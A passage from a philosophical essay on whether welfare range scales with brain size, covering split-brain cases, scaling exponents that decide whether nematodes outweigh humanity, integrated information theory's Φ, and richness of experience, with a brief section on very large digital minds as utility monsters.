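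A more serious problem comes from Trammell's own caveat that severe pain in one arm may change how much we can feel in the other. Adding up the parts is therefore less plausible the more extreme the pains are. A welfare range depends on a being's most extreme states, so size could matter a good deal for mild discomfort but much less for welfare ranges.

### A split brain in an ice bath

Trammell and Fischer discussed a case that shows how much size matters. Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Both accept that this produces two streams of experience, one with feeling from the left side of the body and the other with feeling from the right. Is it worse to put this patient in an ice bath than to put someone with an intact brain in one?

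According to Trammell, Fischer holds that each of the two people has nearly all the capacities of the original, perhaps losing a few sophisticated pleasures and pains that need both halves. If each keeps 99% of the original welfare range, the bath is 1.98 times as bad. Trammell thinks each person's experience is about half as large, so together they feel about as much as the original did, minus the same small loss. That makes the bath about 0.99 times as bad.

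Dividing a brain equally among *n* minds multiplies total welfare by n^(1−b), so each answer corresponds to a scaling exponent *b*:

| View | Welfare range of each half | Badness of the bath | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer | 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.01 |
| Trammell | 0.495 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Needed for humanity to tie with nematodes | 0.42 | 0.84 | 1.26 |

Trammell's view is that welfare grows slightly faster than size. It takes about 28 halvings to get from a human brain to one the size of a nematode's. If each halving reduces total welfare by 1%, dividing a human brain's worth of neurons among nematodes preserves three-quarters of its welfare. Soil nematodes would then have 127 times humanity's total weight if they were certainly sentient, and 1.3 times at a 1% credence in their sentience. For the two populations to have equal weight if nematodes were certainly sentient, each halving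 would have to reduce total welfare by about a sixth.

The 0.99 is a guess, and Trammell didn't propose it as a scaling law. In 2025 Trammell added that if the right hemisphere has much less capacity for welfare than the left, the two halves may together have significantly less than the whole. That would imply a higher exponent, but it would reflect what each hemisphere specialises in, so it would be weak evidence about the brains of small animals.

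Real split-brain patients may not settle the dispute either. Rethink Priorities doubts that a split brain contains more than one subject, and the operation leaves the halves connected through deeper structures, including the brainstem. The case works better as a thought experiment in which the brain is completely divided.

### Taking a brain apart

Trammell uses the same case to argue for superlinear scaling in general. On Fischer's view, cutting the brain nearly doubles the suffering in the bath. But a living brain has something a rock lacks that lets it produce pleasure and pain, and it presumably has more of this while it works as one integrated system. Cutting it in two breaks some of its functions and brings it closer to being "a valueless pile of neurons in a box."

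Suppose someone rebuilds a brain as the brains of several smaller animals, then of many still smaller ones. Under sublinear scaling, total welfare grows with each step until only loose neurons remain, when it drops to zero. Trammell finds this rise and fall suspicious. It seems more straightforward that taking a brain apart should never raise its total value. Even most panpsychists, who may grant each particle a little experience, would say that a brain is more than the sum of its parts.

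If the total must never rise, n^(1−b) can't exceed 1, so *b* must be at least 1. The argument rules out sublinear scaling but not linear scaling, under which the total can stay the same while the pieces are working brains and collapse when they stop working.

Taken literally, linear scaling implies that the 86 billion loose neurons in the pile at the end have as much welfare as the brain they came from, which is absurd. An exponent of 1.25 gives them about 0.2% as much, which is closer to nothing. But the pile is worthless because its neurons are disconnected. A nematode's neurons form a complete, working system, so we can't infer from the pile how much a nematode can feel.

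One can also reject the premise that total welfare can't rise. There is nothing suspicious about a gardener being able to divide one large clump of perennials into six healthy plants, even though shredding the clump would leave none. Trammell could answer that dividing the clump increases the number of plants but not the amount of plant matter, and that welfare is like the amount. But whether welfare is like the amount is the question in dispute, and the dismantled brain doesn't settle it.

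Tomasik's examples support both sides. In *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?*, he observes that cutting a large painting into four wouldn't multiply its value by four. This favours Trammell, but an insect's brain is complete, unlike a quarter of a painting. Four small paintings would be a fairer comparison, and they could easily be worth more than one large one. Tomasik's case of moving half a brain into another body, described earlier, also suggests that division can add value. A defender of superlinear scaling can reply that we are responding to the extra body, which can have its own friends and job, rather than to any extra capacity for feeling.

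### Welfare in the connections

A stronger case for superlinear scaling would identify something that produces welfare and grows faster than the number of neurons. Interactions between parts of the brain are an obvious candidate. Suppose that feelings arise when one of several deep brain regions reinforces one of the cortex's small repeated columns of cells, and that each such pairing adds a bit of welfare. Ten regions and ten columns make 100 pairs. Doubling both makes 400, so welfare grows with the square of brain size. If a feeling needs one part from each of three kinds, doubling the number of each kind multiplies the combinations by eight, so welfare grows with the cube of brain size.

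Even an exponent of 2 would prevent swamping by the animals considered so far. Soil nematodes would together have less than a millionth of humanity's weight, even if we were certain they were sentient.

This requires every kind of part to become more numerous as brains grow. If a larger brain has more columns but the same set of deep regions, the number of pairs grows only in proportion to the columns, and scaling is linear again. The pairs must also actually interact. With six kinds of part, each part in a brain a hundred times larger has ten billion times as many possible combinations, and most of them could never affect anything. If only interactions that happen count, and each becomes rarer or weaker as brains grow, the exponent could be anything from well below 1 to well above it.

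Counting synapses, the connections between neurons, gives a rough idea of how fast actual interactions might grow with brain size. The nematode *C. elegans* has around 7,000 synapses among its 302 neurons, or about 23 per neuron. Common estimates for the human brain run from 100 trillion to a quadrillion, or about 1,200 to 12,000 per neuron. If welfare were proportional to synapses, it would grow from worms to people as neuron count raised to a power of about 1.2 to 1.3. Soil nematodes together would then have 0.4 to 4 times humanity's total weight if they were certainly sentient, and less than humanity's if the credence in their sentience were 10%.

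Counting synapses gives roughly the result the reply needs, and the numbers weren't chosen to avoid swamping. But this is still linear scaling, with a different proxy. Shriver's objections apply to it too, because a brain can contain extra connections that make no difference to what it does. Defenders would also have to explain why a synapse should add the same amount of welfare in a worm as in a person.

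### Minds that overlap

On a more radical proposal, welfare grows exponentially with size. This proposal assumes, like the argument for conscious subsystems, that a part of the brain that would be conscious on its own is also conscious inside a larger mind, and adds that these parts can overlap.

The argument that subjects can overlap uses a thought experiment in which a surgeon slowly separates a healthy person's hemispheres, either of which could sustain the person on its own. By the end there are two subjects. If subjects can't overlap, the original subject must vanish at some moment and two new ones must appear. If that happens when the surgeon cuts the last fibre, reconnecting one fibre would end both separate streams of experience, although a single fibre carries hardly any information. If it happens earlier, a tiny cut makes a sudden difference at an arbitrary point. There is no such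 jump if the whole brain and both halves were subjects all along.

Suppose an animal would remain conscious if it lost any 3% of its cortical columns. Then every set containing 97% of the columns is a subject. An animal with 100 columns contains 161,700 such sets, and one with 200 columns contains about 82 billion. Doubling the cortex therefore multiplies the number of subjects by about half a million. If each subject has the same welfare however large the whole brain is, total welfare grows exponentially with the size of the cortex.

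But these subjects share nearly all their parts, and probably nearly all their feelings. If someone hits a large person and a small person on the hand with a hammer, the two blows seem about equally bad, even though the large person may contain vastly more overlapping subjects. The natural explanation is that a pain counts once, however many overlapping subjects share it. If so, exponential growth in the number of subjects does not make welfare grow exponentially.

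Comparisons between people make the proposal even harder to accept. With the 3% figure, adding 100 columns to a large cortex multiplies the number of subjects by about 700,000, so a tiny difference in brain size would give one person hundreds of thousands of times as much welfare as another. A defender could reply that the average subject's welfare shrinks exponentially as the number of subjects grows. But unless the two rates happen to differ only slightly, this shrinkage either cancels the growth in total welfare or leaves it just as absurd.

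### Does 1.25 have independent support?

A critic can object that defenders choose a steep exponent because they dislike the alternative, and some of the reasoning in the literature is open to this charge. *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?* quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia, who argued in 2008 that if all sentient beings had equal moral status and insects were sentient, we would owe insects an enormous amount. DeGrazia finds this highly counterintuitive and takes our lack of concern as a sign that insects have lower status. Tomasik points out that people have a vested interest in disregarding small brains, because having to worry about them makes life much harder. That is a reason to distrust the intuition, though it doesn't show the intuition is false.

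Other defenders appeal to what seems obvious. *Super additivity of consciousness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it absurd that ten animals with 100-gram brains should have about the same moral weight as one with a one-kilogram brain. Its author thinks consciousness grows "far more than linearly" with the size and speed of a neural network, because complex organisation creates it. The post doesn't propose an exponent, and it says nobody can offer anything stronger on this subject than what seems obvious.

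Trammell suspects that most people share the intuition that welfare grows faster than size, since they care much less about insects than about birds. But Trammell also thinks bias could explain this. Superlinear scaling implies that artificial minds slightly larger than ours could have much more welfare than we do, which Trammell doesn't expect people to find intuitive. If people discount smaller minds without giving extra weight to larger ones, they may be favouring minds like their own.

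Experience size gives a less suspect way to estimate the exponent. If the size of the field of experience is proportional to neuron count, and intensity scales with neuron count to the power of 0.188, as Grilo fitted to Fischer's estimates, multiplying the two gives an exponent of 1.188. Soil nematodes would then have about four times humanity's weight if they were certainly sentient, and less than half of humanity's weight at a 10% credence in their sentience. Wild fish would have about two and a half times humanity's weight, and their sentience is harder to doubt. The weak point is the assumption that the field's size is proportional to neuron count, which nobody has measured. If size grew with the square root of neuron count, the combined exponent would be only 0.69.

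Trammell also mentions a more speculative kind of evidence. Some philosophers reason as if they were a random draw from all experiences. If larger experiences are more likely to be drawn, finding yourself human suggests that small animals' experiences are tiny. Suppose that only people and soil nematodes exist, that all are sentient, and that they differ only in experience size. Under linear scaling, the chance of being human is 1 in 170. At the break-even exponent it is 1 in 2, so being human favours the steeper law by 85 to 1. But you would be even more likely to find yourself human if nematodes had no experiences at all. The argument also assumes that you could have been a nematode, which many people would deny.

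There are reasons unrelated to swamping to take exponents above 1 seriously, and two of them lead to figures around 1.2. None of them shows that the exponent is high enough to prevent swamping. Defenders can test whether their choice of exponent is ad hoc by asking what they would do if a new census found ten times as many nematodes. The break-even exponent would rise from 1.26 to 1.38, but nothing inside a worm or a person would have changed. Anyone who then raised their estimate of the true exponent would be fitting it to the conclusion.

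### Minds larger than ours

A rule that gives small brains less than a proportional share of welfare also gives large brains more than one. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. If welfare range scales with neuron count raised to the power 1.25, the elephant's range is about 3.9 times ours. Under this rule, someone who could spare either one elephant or three people an hour of pain that takes up the same share of each one's range should spare the elephant.

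Most of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly helps control movement, so a defender could say that the elephant's total neuron count overstates how much it can feel. That may be true, but the same correction would have to apply to worms and insects, and all the break-even exponents would need recalculating.

Artificial minds could be much larger than those of elephants. If we treat hardware equivalent to one human brain as one unit of size, then at an exponent of 1.25, a single mind of about 84 million units, or about 1% of humanity's combined brainpower, would match the combined welfare range of all eight billion people. At an exponent of 2, about 89,000 units would be enough. A higher exponent therefore gives nematodes less weight relative to humans, but it also lets a smaller artificial mind outweigh humanity.

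In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Utilitarianism seems to require us to sacrifice everything to it. Derek Parfit replied that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best human life. Experience size makes such a life a little easier to imagine, because the monster's pleasures needn't be unimaginably intense if it has enough of them at once.

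Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, similarly suggest that a larger mind might contain a greater amount of maximally intense experience, even if a feeling can't get any more intense once it takes up all of a mind's attention. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for any being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Size is one of nine ways they list for a digital mind to become one. Others include running faster, costing less to support and having a greater capacity for pleasure.

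The scaling reply can work against today's insects even if no such mind exists. A defender can also oppose building one, as the philosopher Nicholas Agar opposes creating "posthumans" whose claims might override ours. If one did exist, though, simple utilitarianism would require us to give it everything and let humanity perish once we were no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and people get 0.01%. This would be almost as good as possible by the utilitarian standard, and people could still do extremely well if digital minds created enough wealth. But the compromise would not change the expected-value comparison, in which these beings' claims would still outweigh ours.

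According to Sebo, the best future would resemble the repugnant conclusion if it contained a vast number of tiny beings, and Nozick's utility monster if it contained a few enormous ones. Sebo adds that a human population would look like a utility monster to much smaller beings and like a repugnant conclusion to much larger ones. If welfare scales superlinearly, humans are already to ants roughly what the utility monster is to us.

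A defender who wants people to outweigh both insects and giant minds could say that welfare rises steeply up to about our size and then levels off. *Super additivity of consciousness* allows for something like this with pain, which it treats as a simple function, so that all large vertebrates may feel pain about as strongly as we do. But if welfare levels off earlier, it has to rise more steeply before that point. If a cow's 3 billion neurons are enough for the full human welfare range, the exponent from cows down to nematodes would have to be about 1.5, rather than 1.26, for humanity to tie with nematodes, assuming nematodes are certainly sentient. Levelling off exactly at human size avoids the need for a steeper rise, but Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the relationship between size and welfare changed just at our size.

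## Scaling by integrated information

The scaling rules so far use the number of parts in a brain. Integrated information theory assigns every system a number, Φ (phi), for how much consciousness it has, based on how its parts affect one another. If welfare range were proportional to Φ, defenders of the scaling reply would not need to choose an exponent, because the wiring of worms and people would determine the gap between their welfare ranges.

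The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi devised the theory and has revised it several times. According to the review *Integrated information theory* (2026), the theory began from two features of experience. Every experience is a unified whole and is one of a vast repertoire of possible experiences.

### The photodiode

Tononi's usual example of a minimal system is the photodiode, a simple light sensor. In *Qualia*, a person and a photodiode face a blank screen that turns on and off. The photodiode distinguishes two alternatives, which gives log₂(2) = 1 bit of information. A person who sees the light rules out far more alternatives, including a dark screen, a blue screen and any frame from any film. In a 2008 passage that *The Problem with Phi* quotes, Tononi concluded that the photodiode has "exactly 1 bit of consciousness."

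The information must also be integrated. A camera chip with a million on-off sensors has 2^1,000,000 possible states, but the sensors don't interact. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* points out that cutting the chip into its separate sensors wouldn't change the camera's performance. The theory therefore treats the chip as a million tiny systems rather than one large one.

Version 3.0 of the theory, which *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* set out in 2014, reduced an ordinary photodiode's score from one bit to zero. The photodiode's detector sends a signal to its output but gets none back, so the detector has no cause inside the device and the output has no effect inside it. Any purely feed-forward network also scores zero, however complicated it is. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical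 Zombies*, trace this requirement for feedback to the theory's assumption that experience is a unified whole. A photodiode with a feedback loop between its two parts scores slightly above zero.

### Two units that copy each other

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022), the current version of the theory, defines two quantities. φ_s ("small phi") measures how far a system resists division into separate parts. Φ ("big phi") is the sum of the causal contributions of the system's parts and of the overlaps between them, and in the theory this sum is the amount of consciousness.

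Take two units, A and B, each of which is either on or off. At every tick, each unit copies the other's previous state. Both are on now, so both will certainly be on at the next tick. To find φ_s, we replace connections with random noise and see how much less likely that outcome becomes. The loss is

p × log₂(p / p_cut)

where p is the outcome's probability in the intact system and p_cut is its probability after the cut. The unit is the ibit, or intrinsic bit.

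If we cut only the connection from B to A, A is equally likely to be on or off next. The probability that both units will be on drops from 1 to 1/2, a loss of 1 ibit. If we cut both connections, it drops to 1/4, a loss of 2 ibits. Working backwards from the present state to its cause gives the same losses. Under the theory, φ_s is the loss from the cut with the smallest loss relative to the largest loss that such a cut could cause. That maximum is 1 ibit per connection here, so the two cuts tie. The larger loss is used in a tie, so φ_s is 2 ibits.

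Φ adds up what the parts of the system contribute. A's state has a cause in B and an effect on B, which contributes 1 ibit, and B's state contributes another in the same way. The pair adds nothing beyond what the two units contribute separately. A's cause and effect also overlap, because both consist of B being on, and this adds 1 ibit. B's cause and effect overlap too, which adds 1 more, so Φ is 4 ibits.

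If we remove the connection from B to A and let outside light control A, we have the feed-forward photodiode. Adding noise to a connection that doesn't exist changes nothing, so the smallest loss is zero and so is φ_s. A thermostat whose sensor only drives a switch also has a φ_s of zero.

### Does Φ fall steeply enough?

The answer depends on the version of the theory. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson analysed an earlier version in which Φ can't exceed the system's total information, which is *n* bits for *n* on-off units. If every brain reached this maximum, Φ would scale linearly with neuron count, and soil nematodes would keep their 169-fold advantage over humanity. Even if a human brain reached its maximum of 86 billion bits and each nematode had only 1 bit, the 60 billion nematodes per person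 would together have about 70% of that person's Φ.

In version 4.0, Φ can grow far faster because it counts combinations. A system of *n* units has up to 2^n − 1 irreducible parts, and any set of them may overlap, so there can be up to 2^(2^n − 1) − 1 overlaps. Three units allow up to 127 overlaps, and six allow up to about 9 billion billion.

In *Upper bounds for integrated information*, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2023) conjecture that the densely connected grid of neurons at the back of the human cortex has a "hyper-astronomical" Φ. If they are right, the gap in Φ between people and very simple systems would far exceed the factor of 10^20 that the scaling reply needs for bacteria. If each of the world's 10^30 bacteria had the 4 ibits of the two-unit loop, their combined Φ would be about 4 × 10^30 ibits, which is tiny by comparison.

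Nobody knows the Φ of a bacterium, a nematode or a person. Exact calculation becomes impractical at roughly a dozen units, and a nematode has about 300 neurons. A bacterium's chemical network could be much more integrated than two units copying each other.

We also can't estimate Φ from neuron count, because wiring matters so much. Albantakis and colleagues compared two networks of six units each. One is a ring in which each unit copies the one before it. The other is a lattice in which units with different inputs and outputs interact along many paths. The ring has a Φ of 7.65 ibits and the lattice 6,747, nearly 900 times as much. The cerebellum also counts for little under the theory because its modules are weakly linked, though it holds about 69 billion of a person's 86 billion neurons. Elephants have more neurons than people, but most of them are in the cerebellum, so scaling by Φ would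 remove much of the advantage that neuron counts give them.

### Aaronson's objection and the conscious grid

Aaronson objected that Φ can be enormous in systems that do almost nothing. His example updates a list of *n* numbers by replacing each with a weighted sum of all the others and itself. He chose the weights so that information from each part of the list spreads widely to the rest. If the numbers run from 0 to p − 1, then

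Φ = (n / 2) × log₂ p

which is half of all the information in the system. Similar arithmetic helps CD players correct errors. With *n* at about 10^14, Aaronson says, Φ would exceed any plausible upper limit for a human brain.

Aaronson argues that a real machine could have a high Φ even though its components can't all connect directly to one another, because sparse wiring can work nearly as well. In an expander graph, every group of components feeds into a larger group, even if each component has only three connections. Each component can follow a rule as simple as XOR, which turns its output on when an odd number of its inputs are on. If Φ measures consciousness, such circuits could be "unboundedly more conscious than humans are."

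Tononi accepted the conclusion in a 14-page reply, which Aaronson quotes at length in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi went further and said that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious. He argues that a theory should be judged by facts about the brain rather than by intuitions about grids. Removing the cerebellum hardly affects our consciousness, while removing the cortex eliminates it, and the theory explains the difference by how each is wired. He also argues that the experience of looking at a blank wall contains countless locations, each above, below, near to or far from others, even though it seems empty, and that a grid has the causal relations needed to produce that structure.

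Aaronson replied that although seeing a wall feels like something, this doesn't show that being a wall does. A rope also looks structured, yet the theory gives almost no Φ to gates arranged in a line. We also don't know that the cerebellum lacks a consciousness of its own. Aaronson argues that if we can still treat it as a fact that the cerebellum is unconscious, and test theories against that, we should be able to do the same with the grid. Similarly, if a thermometer gave boiling water a lower temperature than ice, we would conclude that the thermometer was broken.

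I don't think either Aaronson's or Tononi's answer helps defenders of the scaling reply. If Aaronson is right, Φ doesn't measure consciousness. If Tononi is right, it does, but a simple system can still have high Φ.

### A very simple ring

Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, proved that an even plainer system can have a huge Φ in version 4.0. Its *N* units form a ring, and at each tick every unit takes the XOR of itself and its next two neighbours. For any ring of at least eight units whose number isn't a multiple of three, Mayeux proved that the whole ring is more integrated than any part of it. When all the units are on, Φ is at least

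2^⌊N²/8⌋ × 2^(−N) / (2N) − 1

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The minimum is about 27 million ibits at 20 units and 1.8 × 10^46 at 40. Mayeux's computer-checked proof covers both results.

The growth rates differ enormously between versions:

| System | Version | How Φ grows with *n* units |
|---|---|---|
| Line of gates | Earlier | Stays roughly constant |
| Square grid | Earlier | √n |
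| Expander graph | Earlier | n |
| Mayeux's ring | 4.0 | At least 2^⌊n²/8⌋ × 2^(−n) / (2n) − 1 |
| Upper limit for any system | 4.0 | Roughly n² × 2^(2^n) |

Under the earlier measure, closing a line into a ring would change Φ little, because cutting the ring in two places severs only a few connections. In version 4.0, one ring of 40 gates has more than 10^15 times the combined Φ of 10^30 two-unit loops. Scaling by Φ can therefore make the simplest systems negligible while giving great weight to a slightly larger system whose rule can be stated in one sentence.

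It is unclear whether a ring could outweigh a person. If the cortex's Φ is anywhere near the upper limit, no ring that would fit in the universe could match it. If its Φ grows no faster than the ring's, a ring with as many gates as the cortex has neurons would be enough.

Adding one unit to the 40-unit ring multiplies its proven minimum Φ by about 500, and the factor is larger for bigger rings. If the Φ of cortexes grew at a similar rate, comparisons between people would be as absurd as they are under exponential scaling. We could instead use the logarithm of Φ, which for Mayeux's ring grows with the square of the number of units. If brains followed the same law, this would be steep enough to prevent swamping by nematodes, but we have no basis in the theory for taking a logarithm.

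### Only one mind among overlapping candidates

A brain contains many overlapping groups of neurons that could each have a positive φ_s. Under the theory's exclusion rule, of any overlapping groups, only the one with the highest φ_s is conscious. In a three-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, one pair of units has a φ_s of 0.17, compared with 0.06 for one of its members and 0.13 for all three units, so only the pair is conscious.

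This rules out conscious subsystems inside a larger mind but allows separate minds to exist side by side. After finding the group of units with the most integrated information, one repeats the search among the remaining units until none are left. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that the regions outside a person's main conscious network may form a large number of much smaller conscious networks.

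Under the rule, conscious beings can also lose their consciousness. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* gives the example of people at a workshop who communicate so intensely that the group becomes more integrated than any of its members. The group would then become conscious, and the people would become "zombies" with no experience.

This makes an expected-value sum of welfare sensitive to tiny differences in integration. The rule selects the group of units with the highest φ_s, but Φ measures how much consciousness a group has, so the selected group need not have the most Φ. In one of the six-unit networks, the whole network doesn't count as a mind because a group of four units is slightly more integrated. A small change in wiring could replace one high-Φ mind with several low-Φ ones, or the reverse, while barely changing the system's outward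 behaviour.

### Why ordinary computers score low

The theory also separates software from the hardware that runs it. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) compared pairs of systems built from simple on-off units, where one system was a basic stored-program computer that reproduced everything the other did. They found that two systems can do the same thing without having the same experience, whatever function the computer simulates. On this theory, a computer could reproduce a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons, without reproducing the person's experience. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) conclude that digital computers would experience "next to nothing."

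The reason is that a computer doesn't form one integrated whole. According to Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, it breaks down into small conscious systems, each with a trivial Φ. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) adds that this holds whatever software the computer runs.

So running a million simple learning programs wouldn't create a million subjects. The candidate subjects would be the small systems in the hardware, which would exist even if the computer were running a spreadsheet. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip breaks down into 50 billion two-unit loops with a Φ of 4 ibits each. Their combined Φ would be 2 × 10^11 ibits, about one part in 10^35 of the minimum Φ for a single 40-unit ring.

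This protection depends on the computer's design. A silicon brain with a causal structure like ours would be conscious in the same sense we are, and a physical ring of XOR gates could have a large Φ even though a simulation of it would not. The protection also depends on integrated information theory being right. Findlay and colleagues contrast the theory with computational functionalism, on which performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Someone who gives functionalism a 10% chance, and thinks simple learners would be conscious if it is true, still has to count them at a tenth of their number.

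### How the theory has fared in experiments

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) directly tested integrated information theory against global workspace theory, the broadcasting account of consciousness. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what would count as success or failure. The researchers studied 256 participants using brain scans, magnetic recordings from outside the head and electrodes inside the skull.

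*Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed, and the researchers who tested them did not declare a winner. Integrated information theory had predicted sustained synchronisation within the back of the cortex, which the researchers didn't find. Global workspace theory had predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a stimulus disappeared. They didn't find that either, although the same sites responded strongly when the stimulus appeared.

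In February 2026, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues published *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, a plan for a further test in monkeys and mice.

The 2025 result counts against one of the theory's claims about where and how consciousness arises in people. It is only weak evidence about scaling, because nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain. Even a clear success for the theory wouldn't have shown that a system with twice the Φ has twice as much consciousness, or that a grid of logic gates is conscious.

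### From consciousness to welfare

Even if Φ measures the amount of consciousness, it doesn't measure pleasure or pain. Albantakis and colleagues list the properties they think every experience must have, such as being unified and structured. They leave out affect, the way mood often colours an experience, so their account allows experiences without it. A huge grid might therefore have an experience something like seeing a blank wall, and neither like nor dislike it. On Trammell's view that welfare is intensity multiplied by size, such an experience would have no welfare, however large it was.

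Φ also describes a system in one state, while a welfare range compares two states. In a five-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues analysed, turning one unit off raised Φ, although permanently disabling the same unit cut Φ from 10.79 to 3.31. Nothing suggests that the state with the higher Φ felt better or worse. To get a welfare range from Φ, we would need a rule for how much of a system's experience can be pleasant or unpleasant, and how intense those feelings can become.

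A defender of the scaling reply could use Φ only as an upper limit on how good or bad a system's experience can be. A system with hardly any experience presumably can't suffer much, but one with a great deal of experience might not suffer at all. This would keep two-unit loops from swamping people without implying that grids are in agony. But it assumes that a minimal experience can't consist entirely of intense pain, a possibility that the agent's-eye view of simple minds leaves open. Even a small credence that grids can feel good or bad could also still give them great weight. If the chance is one in a trillion, the 40-unit ring's Φ multiplied by that chance is still over 10^34 ibits.

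In *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, Pautz (2015) raises the more basic question of what an "amount of consciousness" is. If a grid has ten times the Φ of your brain, the theory implies that it has ten times your amount of consciousness. That might mean its experience is more vivid, more detailed or spread over a larger field, and these would have different consequences for welfare. A more vivid pain is plausibly worse, but a more detailed view of a blank wall need not be better or worse.

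## Scaling by richness of experience

"Amount of consciousness" could also mean richness, which is how many differences a mind's experience contains. A thermostat has only two or three states, so if it feels anything, its experience must contain extremely few differences. A defender of the scaling reply could therefore make welfare range proportional to richness. But richness might be measured by the number of states a system can tell apart, the detail in its perception, or the number of grades of good and bad it can feel. These measures grow at very different rates as systems get larger.

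### Perceptual and evaluative richness

Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, distinguish detail in perception from detail in feeling. Perceptual richness is how finely an animal consciously perceives its surroundings, and it differs from sense to sense. Elephants probably have much richer experiences of smell than people do, but less detailed vision. Visual richness has several components: bandwidth (how much the animal sees at once), acuity (how many just-noticeable differences it can detect) and categorisation power (its ability to sort what it sees into kinds).

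Evaluative richness concerns feelings that are good or bad. Its bandwidth is how many considerations an animal weighs at once, and its acuity is the smallest difference in them that the animal responds to. In one experiment, rats could reach a sugar solution only by entering a cold chamber, and they put up with colder air for sweeter solutions. Iguanas and hermit crabs make similar trade-offs, but as of 2020, researchers had not compared how finely different species make these trade-offs.

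Only evaluative richness bears directly on welfare.

Fine discrimination doesn't prove fine-grained experience. People with blindsight, a condition caused by brain damage, can use information about objects that they report not seeing. Octopus eyes detect the polarisation of light rather than its colour, but *Octopus consciousness* argues that rich senses needn't produce rich perception, and that what an animal perceives may not be conscious.

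Birch and colleagues reject any single scale of animal consciousness. They think it "barely makes sense" to ask whether a person is more conscious than an octopus, because each species has its own profile. If one animal exceeds another on every component of visual richness, we can say its visual experience is richer. If it has greater acuity but less bandwidth, there may be no overall answer.

Andrew Lee, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, is more sympathetic to rankings. In *Degrees of Consciousness* (2023), he argues that the main objections to the idea of degrees fail, and that on most theories some creatures are more conscious than others, though whether they are depends on which theory is correct. But the scaling reply needs more than a ranking. To compare a person with 60 billion nematodes, we need to know how many times greater the person's welfare range is than a nematode's,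 and something can come in degrees without having meaningful ratios. For example, 20°C is hotter than 10°C but not twice as hot.

### Bits or states?

Suppose a system has *n* independent units, each either on or off. One unit has two possible states, two units have four, and *n* units have 2^n. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states, which is *n*. Going from 10 units to 20 doubles the number of bits but raises the number of states from about a thousand to about a million.

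The table shows both measures for a thermostat that is either on or off, a simple learning program that stores one 8-bit number as its estimate of how well it is doing, and a person. Each of the person's 86 billion neurons is counted as an on-off unit.

| System | Bits | States | Welfare range if proportional to bits (person = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 2 | 1 / 86 billion |
| Simple learner | 8 | 256 | 1 / 11 billion |
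| Person | 86 billion | A 1 followed by about 26 billion zeros | 1 |

Counting bits this way is linear scaling again, so soil nematodes keep their 169-fold advantage over humanity. If welfare range were instead proportional to the number of states, no population of thermostats, nematodes or bacteria that could fit in the observable universe would come close to outweighing one person. Neurons don't fire independently, so a brain has fewer usable states than the table implies. But even if only one neuron in a million were independent, the number of states would still have nearly 26,000 digits.

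This is far steeper than the reply needs, and it has the same fault as other exponential rules, since one extra independent neuron would double a person's welfare range. It also favours some very simple devices. A camera chip with a million on-off sensors has 2^50,000 times as many states as a honeybee's 950,000 neurons would have, so if both could feel, the chip's welfare range would be larger by that factor.

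Counting states also makes welfare depend on where we draw the boundary of a system. Ten unconnected two-state thermostats have 20 states in total if we count them separately but 1,024 if we treat them as one system, though they have ten bits either way. Counting states therefore requires a rule for which parts form a single mind, such as the one in integrated information theory.

Grades of feeling can grow more slowly than either measure. Suppose a brain represents how bad something is by how many of *n* neurons are firing, and each neuron is somewhat unreliable. The highest possible total is proportional to *n*, but the random variation in the total is proportional to √n. The number of levels that the brain can reliably tell apart is therefore proportional to

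n / √n = √n

A brain with a hundred times as many neurons can distinguish only ten times as many grades. If welfare range were proportional to the number of grades, the scaling exponent would be one half, and soil nematodes would have about three million times humanity's weight if they were certainly sentient. The same *n* units can give sublinear, linear or exponential scaling, depending on what we count.

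### Range and resolution

Adding states between a mind's best and worst divides its welfare range more finely but doesn't extend it, just as adding millimetre marks to a ruler doesn't make it longer.

According to Shriver, the philosopher Henry Shevlin has described two ways the scale of feeling might change when a mind gains more grades of feeling. On the compression account, the ends of the scale stay where they are and the grades between them get closer together. On the expansion account, the grades keep their spacing and the ends move apart. The scaling reply depends on the expansion account, because compression leaves every sentient being with the same welfare range, however coarse its feelings are, as in the agent's-eye argument.

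Even an enormous number of extra states might not move the ends very far. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the welfare in each of a system's 2^n states is a random draw from the same bell curve. With more draws, the best and worst become more extreme, but only slowly. For large *n*, the best state is about

√(2 × ln(2^n)) ≈ 1.18 × √n

standard deviations above the average. The number of states grows exponentially while the welfare range grows with the square root of *n*. If every unit instead added its own fixed amount of good or bad feeling, the range would grow linearly.

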